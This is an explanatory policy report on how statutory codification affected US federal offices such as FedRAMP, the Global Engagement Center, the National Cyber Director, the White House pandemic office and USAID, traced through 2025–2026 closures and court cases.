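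Some conservatives saw 18F as a left-wing group, and it had worked on Direct File, a free government tax-filing service that many Republicans opposed. FedRAMP had no comparable opponents. Its main critics wanted it to approve services faster, and companies that sell cloud software had a strong interest in keeping it open. It was also useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and it prioritized AI services in the 20x process. GSA would probably have kept FedRAMP even without a statute.

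Cost explains less, because the offices were all tiny by federal standards. 18F's early losses gave critics an argument, but closing it could not have saved a noticeable share of the budget. The Digital Service's usefulness worked against it, since a team with no access to other agencies' systems would have been much less attractive to DOGE.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Congress does not choose at random which offices to codify. The fellowship and FedRAMP got their statutes because they already had supporters in both parties, who might have defended them in 2025 anyway. A program without a statute also survived. According to Nextgov/FCW, the US Digital Corps, an early-career GSA fellowship that no statute requires, was still part of the government's technology recruitment in January 2026.

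The best evidence that the statutes mattered is Executive Order 14210, which told agencies deciding what to cut to look first at functions the law did not require. This is stronger evidence than the number of programs that survived. At GSA in February 2025, the instruction made 18F more vulnerable to cuts and gave some protection to FedRAMP and the fellowship, whatever officials thought of their work. One closure is not enough to tell how much the instruction mattered compared with 18F's unpopularity.

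There is even weaker evidence that a statute keeps an office doing the same work in the same way. OMB and GSA lawfully replaced nearly all of FedRAMP's rules and procedures while its statute was in force, but they could not turn it into something other than a program for checking the security of cloud services. The US Digital Service had no such limit, and the president gave it a different purpose on his first day in office.

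## The Global Engagement Center and its expiry date

The Global Engagement Center was a State Department office that tracked and countered foreign propaganda. President Obama ordered its creation in March 2016, and that December Congress codified it in a law that also set its closing date, December 23, 2024. Congress did not extend the deadline, and the center closed even though the administration in office wanted to keep it.

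The department moved the work to a new office that no statute required. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that one in April 2025.

### Four offices in ten years

In 2006, the State Department began setting up centers to answer terrorist propaganda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Engagement Center*. A Counterterrorism Communication Center opened that summer, and a Global Strategic Engagement Center replaced it in 2008. The Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications took over in about 2010, and Obama gave it a formal basis with an executive order in September 2011. Its budget was roughly $6 million in fiscal 2015.

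Obama then replaced that center too. *Executive Order 13721* (Obama, 2016) revoked the 2011 order and directed the secretary of state to establish the Global Engagement Center to coordinate the government's messages to foreign audiences about groups such as the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The center could ask other agencies for staff, office space and information, but they had to help only as far as their budgets and missions allowed.

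The order gave the center no end date. It also created a temporary support office under section 3161 of title 5, the law that President Trump later used for DOGE's temporary organization. The support office had to close when its legal time limit ran out, but the order specified that the center would continue without it. A president could therefore have kept the center open indefinitely or closed it at any time.

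### What section 1287 added

Congress codified the center in section 1287 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, the annual law on defense policy. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, sponsored the provision, which widened the center's focus from terrorist groups to all foreign sources of propaganda, including governments. The Congressional Research Service describes the section as essentially requiring the secretary of state to establish the center again, with a different purpose, structure and powers.

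The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title gives the section as Congress amended it in 2018.

| Feature | What section 1287 provided |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | Required the secretary of state to establish the center within 180 days |
| Name | Kept the existing name |
| Duties | Gave the center 11 functions, most of them about coordinating, analyzing and countering foreign propaganda |
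| Leadership | Required a head whom the president appoints; set no term and no Senate confirmation |
| Money | Allowed the Defense Department to transfer up to $60 million a year, for a few years |
| Limits on reorganization | None |
| End date | December 23, 2024 |

The section allowed more money but did not require anyone to provide it. The center's funding was already growing, from about $16 million in fiscal 2016 to an estimated $32 million in 2017. But in 2017 the secretary of state did not ask for the Defense Department transfer, and the State Department reportedly left $19.8 million of its own money for the center unused. Officials said they were reviewing many of the department's offices. Portman and Murphy complained, but the law contained no clause they could enforce.

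Congress responded in 2018 by renewing the transfer power for two more years and requiring the center to "direct" other agencies' work against propaganda as well as lead and coordinate it. The new wording had little effect. A 2022 inspection by the department's inspector general, summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024), found that the center still mostly supported other agencies, some of which had larger programs of their own. The inspector general thought the center was "generally effective" in that supporting role but relied too heavily on contractors.

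The statute did bring stability. The department had replaced each of the three earlier centers within about six years, while the codified center kept its name and its place in the department until the expiry date in the law. It lasted through the first Trump administration, including the year when the department was slow to spend its money.

### One sentence with a date in it

The one-sentence sunset clause reads "The Center shall terminate on the date that is 8 years after" the act became law on December 23, 2016.

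A sunset clause means that an office's supporters must pass a new law to keep it open. If the statute is permanent, opponents who want to close the office must pass a repeal through both houses and either get the president's signature or override a veto. The center's opponents could not have done that in late 2024, because Democrats controlled the Senate and President Biden supported the center. Because of the sunset clause, they only had to block an extension until the deadline passed.

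Supporters can avoid a last-minute fight by acting early, as another part of the same 2016 act shows. The Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act lets the president sanction foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuses or corruption. It was due to expire after six years, in December 2022, but Congress repealed the expiry date that April.

Portman and Murphy tried to do something similar for the center in June 2021, when they introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2021) to change its end date and make hiring easier. The bill would have extended the center through 2027, according to a summary by LegiList. That December Congress enacted a hiring power much like the one in the bill but did not change the end date. In December 2023 it passed a provision requiring the Defense Department to report any money or staff it supplied to the center, and again left the date unchanged. By then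 the center had become much more controversial.

### The argument about Americans' speech

The center spent much of its money on grants to outside groups, including American ones, that worked on disinformation. Critics said some of these groups also helped suppress conservative speech in the United States. In 2023, Elon Musk called the center the "worst offender" in government censorship, according to New Kontinent's *US nerve center to combat China and Russia global propaganda shut down*. The state of Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group, says its clients in the case suffered "blacklisting and demonetization" that the department had promoted (NCLA, 2025).

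The center answered that its awards were only for studying and countering foreign disinformation. Section 1287 allowed it to use its funds only to counter foreign propaganda that threatened national security.

That limit could not settle the dispute, because it governed only what a grant paid for, not what a group did with its other money. The center could obey the law and still strengthen an organization whose separate work led American publishers to lose advertising. *While Taxpayers Were Sleeping*, a report from Rep. Brian Mast's office, made roughly this argument, accusing the center of supporting domestic censorship "indirectly" through grants to groups that restricted American speech in their general activities. It also said that some awards had paid for technology that other people used to censor Americans, while acknowledging that the grantees had not used it that way.

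Some complaints were about the center's own conduct. It occasionally named American websites and social media accounts that it believed were spreading foreign propaganda, according to FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran*. Foreign propaganda often reaches Americans through other Americans who repeat it, so an office that tracks it will have trouble looking only abroad. Kaminsky (2025) argued in *Obama's 'Censorship' Office Goes Bankrupt* that the center had broken its mandate to work only overseas.

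In August 2026, after the center had closed, Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents that she said proved it had taken part in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. DiResta (2026) disputed that reading in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*. The evidence for indirect harm through grantees is stronger than the evidence that the center itself set out to silence Americans, but the claim of indirect harm was enough to make renewal difficult.

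### The last month of 2024

As a compromise, supporters proposed using the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2025 to extend the center through fiscal 2031 and tighten the rules on its grants. The secretary of state would have had to deny grants to groups that engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship, and certify this to Congress before paying out any money. State Department officials lobbied for an extension, but negotiators removed it from the final bill, as CyberScoop's *State Department's disinformation office to close after funding nixed in NDAA* (2024) reported. The final bill also left out the speech safeguards.

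On December 17, Representative Tom Cole, a Republican, introduced a stopgap spending bill that included a one-year extension for the center. The House took no further action on that bill. The version that Congress enacted on December 21 omitted the extension, and the center closed two days later.

Both attempts depended on large bills about other subjects. Small offices are commonly renewed this way because Congress rarely has time for a separate vote on one. But an office can then lose its renewal in negotiations over a defense or spending bill, without either chamber voting on the office itself.

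The State Department said the center would "terminate by operation of law". Biden could not override the statute with the 2016 executive order. If Congress had never codified the center, he could have kept it open until he left office on January 20.

### The office that replaced it

The sunset clause ended the center but did not forbid the department to do the same work, and the department then acted on its own authority. It reorganized the center into an office called the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*.

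The hub seems to have kept most of the center's workforce. New Kontinent put the center's staff at 120. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation* reported that the hub had 40 employees in April 2025 and had lost about 80 contractors the month before. Those figures also add up to about 120, although the outlets may have counted people differently.

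This continuity angered the center's critics. NCLA's *Sec'y of State Marco Rubio Admits State Dept. Part of Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025) accused the Biden administration of having "sidestepped" Congress. The complaint has some political force, because Congress had considered two extensions that month and passed neither. It is weaker as a legal argument, because Congress had ended one named center, and not passing an extension did not ban the rest of the department from countering foreign propaganda. The Congressional Research Service wrote that month that the work would continue and that members of Congress might want to keep overseeing it.

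The hub was much easier to close than the center had been. In March 2025 the department dismissed the contractors and cut nearly all the related contracts. Because the hub relied heavily on contractors, a practice the inspector general had criticized in 2022, the department could remove about two-thirds of the workforce without a reduction in force. On April 16 Rubio put the remaining 40 employees on paid leave and announced that the hub was closing. He accused it of working to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Democrats objected that the closure gave ground to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.

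The hub had lasted just under four months, and less than three under an administration that opposed it.

Even if Congress had passed the extension through 2031, the statute might not have preserved the whole operation. Rubio would have needed another act of Congress to abolish the center, and a court could have enforced that requirement if someone with standing had sued. But section 1287 set no minimum staff and allowed grants without requiring them, so he could still have dismissed the contractors, stopped making grants and given the 11 functions to a few employees. The Minority Business Development Agency's statute, by contrast, required its grants.

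Cole's one-year extension would have given the center the same limited protection until December 2025. Instead, the center's statutory authority expired 28 days before the inauguration of a president whose administration wanted to eliminate the center.

### Choosing what expires, and when

The center's deadline fell at an especially bad time for renewal. The law that set its eight-year sunset was signed just after one presidential election, so the center expired just after another. A departing administration has little influence in those weeks, and any bill that has not passed by early January lapses when the outgoing Congress ends. A deadline the following summer would have given the new Congress time to hold hearings and vote. The Republicans who controlled that Congress might well have let the center expire anyway, but Rubio would have had to work within section 1287 until then.

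Drafters also have to decide what a sunset clause ends. The U.S. Code's *Management of foreign affairs* (2019) section preserves the original Global Magnitsky clause, which would have ended the president's power to impose new sanctions but left existing ones in force. Section 1287 had no such provision for work in progress and did not specify who would take over the center's staff, records or unfinished grants, so the department had to decide.

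A milder expiry clause, like the one in the Minority Business Development Act, ends only the authorization of funding and leaves the office in place.

Congress has good reasons to include a sunset. A temporary office may attract votes that a permanent one would not, and an end date makes Congress reconsider an office whose work touches on free speech. A 2026 bill to codify the AI center at NIST includes a five-year sunset. But the Global Engagement Center's deadline produced less scrutiny than its supporters or critics might have hoped for. Congress let the office lapse without deciding what rules should apply to similar work. Four months later, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Mast was still promising that Congress would write free speech safeguards into law.

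Section 1287 also assigned its 11 functions to "the Center" rather than to the secretary of state. This protected the center while it existed, but once it closed, nobody had the duties. If Congress had also given the secretary a permanent duty to counter foreign propaganda, Rubio could still have closed the hub, but he would have had to assign the work to someone else.

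## Two White House offices that Congress rebuilt after they were abolished

In May 2018 President Trump's new national security adviser, John Bolton, eliminated the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator and merged a White House directorate that dealt with pandemics into a larger one. No statute required the post or the directorate, but Congress later passed laws creating an office for each subject. Roughly the opposite happened with the Global Engagement Center, which Congress codified while it was operating before letting the statute expire.

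The two laws are similar, and since January 2025 both have applied to President Trump, whose first administration made the 2018 changes. But the cyber office has helped shape the administration's AI policy, while the pandemic office had no staff for about a year.

### The cybersecurity coordinator

Both of the 2018 units belonged to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), through which the president and senior officials set foreign and defense policy. A 1947 statute establishes the council but not most of the units inside it. Presidents and their national security advisers decide how to divide the staff into directorates.

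President Obama created the coordinator's post in 2009, after a review recommended putting one White House official in charge of cyber policy. Much of the job was settling disputes between agencies. For example, when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, while other agencies want the manufacturer to fix it. By 2017 the coordinator ran the process for deciding whether to keep such flaws secret.

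Rob Joyce, the last coordinator, returned to the National Security Agency in the spring of 2018, and Bolton abolished the position instead of filling it. The White House said that two senior directors on the NSC staff already handled cyber policy and that an extra layer of management slowed decisions. Critics replied that a senior director lacked the rank to settle disputes between departments.

### The Solarium Commission and the National Cyber Director

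That August, Congress used the annual defense law to create the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy against major cyberattacks. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, led the commission. In March 2020 it recommended creating a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director with an office close to the president.

The commission first argued that someone near the president has to reconcile the plans of the departments that share the work, because each has its own mission and budget. Earlier White House cyber posts had depended on each president's preferences, as Bolton's decision showed. Senate confirmation would also give Congress an official who could testify, which NSC staff rarely do.

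It was reasonable to object that presidents normally choose how to organize their own advisers, and that a director whom the president ignores has little influence. A separate office could also duplicate the NSC's work. President Biden appointed Anne Neuberger as deputy national security adviser for cyber in January 2021, months before he nominated the first National Cyber Director, and the two jobs overlapped.

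Congress put the new cyber office in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed the act for reasons that had little to do with the office, mainly legal protections for internet platforms and the renaming of military bases. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section makes the director the president's principal adviser on cyber policy. The director leads planning for responses to major attacks, reports to Congress every year, and reviews departments' budget proposals to see whether they fit the national cyber strategy. But the section leaves every department head's authority unchanged and gives the director no power to direct military operations, intelligence work or criminal investigations. If the director thinks the Energy Department plans to spend too little on protecting its networks, the director can tell the secretary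 and the president but cannot change the budget proposal.

The statute provided no money. Chris Inglis, the first director, took office in July 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States National Cyber Director*, and had to start with a small sum from a White House contingency fund. Congress provided $21 million that November in the same infrastructure law that codified the Minority Business Development Agency. In December, Congress let the office borrow employees from other agencies for up to three years without paying for them.

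### A merger or a closure?

The Obama administration set up the NSC's directorate for global health security and biodefense after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In May 2018 its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House, and Bolton combined the directorate with two others that worked on arms control and weapons of mass destruction.

Few people outside government noticed the closure until the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, wrote in the Washington Post that Trump had closed the White House's pandemic office. She argued that this contributed to the slow American response, because the directorate's job had been to spot an outbreak early and press agencies to act.

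Tim Morrison, who had led the combined directorate, answered in the same newspaper a few days later. He denied that the White House had dissolved the office. He argued that the three directorates had overlapped, that the NSC staff had grown too large under Obama, and that the merger kept the biodefense experts and made the unit stronger.

The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts. Much of the expertise stayed, but the White House no longer had a senior official whose only job was to prepare for epidemics. It is much harder to say whether that affected the 2020 response. Some of the worst early failures, such as the faulty test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), happened in agencies the directorate had never run.

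### The pandemic office

Biden restored the health directorate by order when he took office in January 2021, but a later president could merge it again just as easily. In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of that year's large spending law. The office opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who had been running the NSC directorate.

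Raj Panjabi, an earlier head of the directorate, told KVIA that the NSC kept responsibility for global biosecurity while the new office focused on threats within the United States. Nikki Romanik, the office's former deputy director, said in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the office led domestic responses to mpox, Marburg virus disease and avian influenza, and mapped the government's spending on vaccines, drugs and tests to find gaps.

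Bolton's changes helped the case for both statutes by giving supporters a real example to cite. Even so, Congress took more than two and a half years to create the cyber office and more than four and a half to create the pandemic office. Both provisions passed as parts of much larger bills, and COVID-19 probably did more than the 2018 merger to bring about the pandemic office.

Each law created a new office alongside the NSC rather than recreating the old unit, and the NSC remained free to keep its own staff on the same subject. Later presidents could therefore assign the work to either the office the law required or the optional NSC staff.

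### Two similar statutes

The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section differs from the cyber director's section mainly on leadership and staff.

| Feature | National Cyber Director | Pandemic office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | "There is established" in the Executive Office of the President | The same |
| Name | Sets the name | Sets the name |
| Duties | Advise the president, coordinate cyber strategy, review budgets, plan for attacks, report to Congress every year | Advise the president, coordinate preparation and response, lead a working group of departments, report to Congress every two years |
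| Leadership | A director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms; the president can remove the director at will | A director whom the president appoints without the Senate |
| Money | Authorizes none | Authorizes none |
| Limits on reorganization | None | None |
| End date | None | None |

Both directors have the same pay grade, near the top of the federal scale. The cyber director may hire as many people as the work needs, and up to 75 of them can be outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. The pandemic director may appoint up to 25 people. Neither law sets a minimum.

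### The cyber office in 2026

Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, led the cyber office from August 2025. The office produced the administration's seven-page cyber strategy, released in March 2026, and contributed to the executive order on AI, as Matishak reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026). Cairncross also met Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after export controls took the company's models offline, and Lutnick invited him to help manage the AI center at NIST.

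Cairncross left in November, and reporters gave different reasons. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described an amicable departure, timed so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. DiMolfetta's sources said the White House had fired him after a series of technology outages (*White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, 2026). Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, wrote that he had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security. These accounts could all be partly true. The statute says the director serves "at the pleasure of the President", so Trump did not need a reason to remove him.

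Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director at once. Within days Trump decided to nominate Davies for the permanent job, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed to serve as acting director in the meantime, according to Matishak's *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (2026). Federal law generally bars a nominee from serving as the acting head, which probably explains the switch.

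The office has lost expertise as well as its director. Its head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and later joined OpenAI. But CISA's head of infrastructure security moved to the office in June, and the administration clearly still wanted someone to run it.

### The pandemic office since January 2025

The pandemic office shrank in stages.

| Date | People in the office |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | 15 at the peak by NOTUS's count; more than 20 by Romanik's |
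| Early January 2025 | 18 |
| After the change of administration | 6 |
| End of June 2025 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 1, on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services |

The figures for 2024 may differ because they count borrowed staff and consultants differently. The first departures were a normal part of the transition. Time magazine reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 18 employees were leaving, including Friedrichs and Romanik, who were political appointees. The new administration did not replace them, and the remaining staff left by the end of June.

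Reports differ on whether Trump chose a director in 2025. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* says the administration appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead the office. Romanik says that press reports of this were wrong and that Parker ran the NSC's biosecurity directorate. Romanik's account is more specific, and Romanik knew the office well but was also a critic of what happened to it. Parker resigned in July 2025, which Romanik says left both the office and the directorate empty.

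If Morrison was right about the 2018 merger, the White House probably had fewer biodefense staff in August 2025, when the law required it to have a pandemic office, than in 2019, before that requirement existed.

In early July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge of the office. It also brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, back to the NSC. By then the government was dealing with a record measles outbreak and hantavirus on a cruise ship, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was in the middle of a large Ebola outbreak. Former officials told NOTUS that both women were well qualified but needed a full staff.

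The White House answered that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. Panjabi pointed to two advantages of using the NSC, its strong policymaking process and its access to a separate computer system that officials sometimes need. But Parker's resignation had left the NSC without a senior biosecurity official too, so for a time these arrangements had few expert staff.

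The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump that September to restore the White House's capacity. KFF, a health policy research group, lists Brenner as the director. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* suggests that Brenner may since have returned to the FDA. If so, the office could be empty again.

### Why one office is used and the other is nearly empty

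The wording of the statutes explains little of the difference. Both laws use the phrase "There is established", and neither sets a minimum staff. The text of the pandemic law was the same when its office had 15 or more people under Biden and when it had none under Trump.

The wording did make it easy to leave the office empty. Nearly all of the office's duties belong to "the Director", so without a director nobody was responsible for them. For example, the director must appoint a liaison to industry within ten days after a federal response to a serious biological threat begins. The office's reports to Congress are due every two years, and the second was due on June 29, 2026, shortly before Brenner arrived.

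Romanik calls maintaining the office a legal obligation, but it would be hard to enforce in court. States could show that they had lost grants from the Minority Business Development Agency, but the pandemic office mostly advises the president and coordinates departments, so few people outside government could prove that its absence had injured them. Courts are also reluctant to order a president to appoint an adviser. In July, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) instead used the Freedom of Information Act to request the office's plans and its outbreak playbook.

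Senate confirmation is the clearest difference between the two laws, and it may have helped the cyber office. A president who wants a permanent director has to nominate someone to the Senate, and senators who approve a director have some interest in what that person does. If Isenstadt and Curi's sources are right, the confirmation calendar determined when Cairncross left.

But the heads of the Minority Business Development Agency and CISA also need Senate confirmation, and both agencies still had deep staff cuts. The cyber office had no confirmed director for the first six months of that term.

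The president's interest is the explanation that fits the evidence best. Inferring Trump's interest from his use of an office would be circular, but there is some separate evidence. He chose Cairncross in February 2025, more than a year before powerful new AI models made cybersecurity more urgent. On pandemics, the White House told NOTUS that it was correcting Biden's "damaging" approach of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. This administration was unlikely to favor an office that Congress had created in response to COVID-19 and that Biden's appointees had built.

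The pandemic office's partial return in 2026 supports the same explanation. Congress had not changed the law. The White House said it had brought in Brenner to help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks", so the president's need for the office had changed.

Trump's interest in the subject was not enough to make him use the pandemic office, however. In 2025 he signed an order on research that could make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. Congress had created the pandemic office to coordinate this kind of policy, but Trump told the White House science office to write the new rules, with deadlines of up to 180 days. The rules were still unfinished in July 2026, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the staff who worked on them.

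The statute still made it easier to bring the pandemic office back. When the White House wanted someone to coordinate its response to the outbreaks, it could put Brenner in a post that already had a title, a list of duties and the power to hire 25 people.

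## The US Agency for International Development

Congress wrote the US Agency for International Development (USAID) into law in 1998, funded it every year, and required officials to consult congressional committees before reorganizing it. At the end of fiscal 2023, USAID had a workforce of more than 10,000, about two-thirds of it overseas, while the pandemic office that stood empty for most of a year had never employed more than about 20 people. The second Trump administration still ended USAID's work in less than six months.

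### From executive order to statute

In September 1961 Congress passed the Foreign Assistance Act, which gave the president most powers over aid and let him choose which officials would use them. That November President Kennedy signed Executive Order 10973, which directed the secretary of state to set up an agency to administer aid, which became USAID. For the next 37 years the agency's legal basis was mainly orders of this kind.

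In the 1990s Congress decided to fold several foreign policy agencies into the State Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*, a bill that both houses approved in the spring of 1998 would have abolished two agencies, one for arms control and one for information abroad, but kept USAID separate, with its head reporting to the secretary of state. President Clinton threatened a veto, mainly over an abortion provision, and Congress moved the reorganization into that October's large spending law as the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998.

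The final version gave Clinton a choice that the spring bill had not. He had 60 days to send Congress a reorganization plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the plan "may provide for the abolition" of USAID and the transfer of all its functions to the State Department. If the plan kept USAID, it had to move certain functions and could make other cuts. Clinton kept the agency, and the power to reorganize it expired.

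| Feature | What the 1998 act provides |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | States that the agency exists as an "independent establishment", unless the 1998 plan abolished it |
| Name | Keeps the existing name |
| Duties | Moved certain functions to the State Department; most aid powers still belong to the president |
| Leadership | An administrator under the "direct authority and foreign policy guidance" of the secretary of state |
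| Money | Sets no amount; Congress funded the agency through yearly spending laws |
| Limits on reorganization | Allowed one plan, with a deadline in 1998 |
| End date | None |

### Does the act require the agency to exist?

The disagreement starts with the opening words of the agency's section in the U.S. Code (2023), "Unless abolished pursuant to the reorganization plan". On one reading, the law gives a president only one way to abolish USAID, and because Clinton did not use it, the agency must exist until Congress passes another law.

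The other reading is that Congress recognized an agency that presidents had created and left them largely free to rearrange it. The section does not use the usual phrase "There is established". The administrator works under the secretary of state, and the president can still decide who exercises the powers in the 1961 act. A president who moves those powers to the State Department could argue that the agency still exists but has less to do.

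The first reading is stronger on abolition. Congress once gave a president written permission to abolish USAID, with a deadline, which would have been pointless if presidents already had that power. The administration came close to accepting this in March 2025, when the State Department told Congress that it intended to propose legislation "to authorize abolishing USAID as an independent establishment".

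But the second reading is stronger on everything short of abolition. The act sets no minimum number of staff or programs. It did list layoffs and ending functions among the things Clinton's plan could include, which suggests that Congress thought large cuts belonged in a plan. However, agencies can normally lay off staff without a plan, and the act does not specify how much a president may cut.

Congress put a more specific limit in its yearly spending laws. Section 7063 of the 2024 law barred the use of its funds to reorganize or redesign the agency without "prior consultation" with the relevant committees, though the committees could not veto the changes. The law defined such changes broadly, to include shrinking the permanent civil or foreign service, reducing the American presence overseas, and eliminating or consolidating an agency.

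### January to September 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14169, which paused foreign development aid for 90 days while officials reviewed it. Four days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio paused new spending and ordered staff to send stop-work notices for existing grants and contracts, with exceptions for emergency food and a few other purposes. The government argued that examining each program first would have taken too much effort. Rubio later exempted lifesaving humanitarian aid and HIV treatment, but the employees' unions said that new payment restrictions made those exemptions largely useless.

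Trump made Rubio acting administrator of USAID on January 30. On February 3 Rubio wrote to Congress that Peter Marocco, whom he had put in charge of day-to-day work, would begin a review and "potential reorganization". By February 7 the agency had put 2,140 of its 4,746 directly hired employees on leave and approved dismissing 791 of its 1,239 personal services contractors, who do the work of ordinary staff under individual contracts. These figures come from Judge Carl Nichols's 2025 opinion in *American Foreign Service Association v. Trump*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

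If the February 3 letter counted as consultation, it gave Congress four days' notice at most before the agency had sidelined nearly half of those employees. The formal notice of reorganization came on March 28, the same day employees received layoff notices. By then Rubio had announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programs, and the agency had kept 898 of its 6,239 grants.

The layoff notices covered "substantially all non-statutory positions" and gave each employee a final date of July 1 or September 2. The State Department planned to hire about 700 people to run the remaining aid, fewer than half of them Americans hired directly. On July 1 Rubio announced that USAID had stopped carrying out foreign assistance and that the State Department would run the programs that fit the administration's policies.

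Rubio defended the cuts by saying the agency had "strayed from its original mission" and cost too much for what it achieved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency*. Many Republicans in Congress agreed. These are reasons to change the law, but they do not show that officials could act before Congress did.

### The money Congress took back

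In March 2025, when USAID was already mostly shut, Congress continued funding most foreign aid accounts at the previous year's level. In July it reversed part of that decision. The Rescissions Act canceled $7.9 billion in diplomacy and foreign aid funds from fiscal 2024 and 2025, most of which would have gone to USAID's programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025).

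The July law was a valid use of Congress's power over spending, and it weakened the claim that the president was defying Congress. But it did not abolish the agency or approve the layoffs, and it canceled much less money than the agency handled in a normal year (more than $35 billion in fiscal 2024).

Trump's pocket rescission of $4.9 billion followed in late August. Of that, $3.2 billion came from the 2024 spending law that grant recipients were trying to enforce in court.

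### Employees and contractors in court

The unions for USAID's foreign service officers and civil servants sued on February 6, 2025, and Oxfam America, a humanitarian group, joined them a week later. They argued that the president could not dissolve an agency that Congress had established. For two weeks, Judge Nichols barred the agency from putting more employees on leave. On February 21 he refused to extend the order because, in his view, losing a job was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an emergency injunction. USAID then dismissed most of its staff, according to *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Trump*, a page by Public Citizen, one of the groups that brought the case.

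On July 25 Nichols dismissed the suit without deciding whether the shutdown was legal. He broke the "dismantling" into separate actions and asked who had suffered from each:

- **Employees.** The unions could complain about lost jobs and working conditions. But Nichols accepted the argument, which the government also made in the Minority Business Development Agency case, that such disputes belong before special boards. The unions could not challenge canceled grants or closed websites, because these had not injured their members in any specific way.
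- **Contractors.** An association of personal services contractors had filed its own suit. Nichols thought its claims were really about contracts, which belong before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. He refused it an injunction.
- **Oxfam.** The group received no money from USAID. It said that the cuts had halted joint projects and forced it to spend more, but Nichols held that the organizations that lost grants had to sue for themselves.

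Each step follows established rules, but together they left nobody able to ask his court whether the 1998 act required the agency to keep operating. The unions appealed. *Judges Call Ruling On USAID Shutdown Standing Unusual* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at least two appeals judges seemed doubtful about the dismissal at the April 2026 hearing, and that one called it "unconventional". The appeal was still pending that summer, and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

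A second group of employees and contractors sued Elon Musk and DOGE in Maryland and did better at first. On March 18, 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang found that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution because Musk had used powers reserved for Senate-confirmed officers and the administration had taken over Congress's authority "to decide whether, when and how to close down an agency" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

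Chuang's order was much narrower than his reasoning. It restored employees' access to email and payment systems and barred DOGE from making further cuts on its own. The cuts could continue if a USAID official with legal authority approved them, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025). That approval was easy to get because Rubio was the acting administrator. The Fourth Circuit appeals court lifted even this order on March 28.

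In August 2025, Chuang dismissed the Maryland case's claims against Trump personally but let the employees pursue Musk and DOGE as a class. The two sides then fought over whether Musk had to testify, and in March 2026 the Fourth Circuit voted 2 to 1 to block his questioning, as Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026) reported. Nearly a year after Chuang's first ruling, the employees were still gathering evidence.

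### Grant recipients in court

Grant recipients had the most direct financial claim, and their cases went to Judge Amir Ali in Washington. In February 2025 Ali ordered the government to lift the general freeze. USAID complied with the wording of the order by lifting the freeze, but it kept the right to review payments and end individual awards under the terms of each award. It ended thousands of them within weeks.

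The government asked the Supreme Court to keep payments for completed work frozen and lost 5 to 4, according to Fox News. The ruling helped the organizations that had done that work, but getting the government to commit the rest of the money Congress had provided was harder.

Ali ordered the government to make that money available, but on August 13, 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 against the grant recipients. Henderson (2025), who wrote the opinion, called it "a case about Executive impoundment". The majority held that only the head of GAO could sue under the Impoundment Control Act (ABC News, 2025), and that the recipients could not avoid that limit by presenting their claim as a constitutional one.

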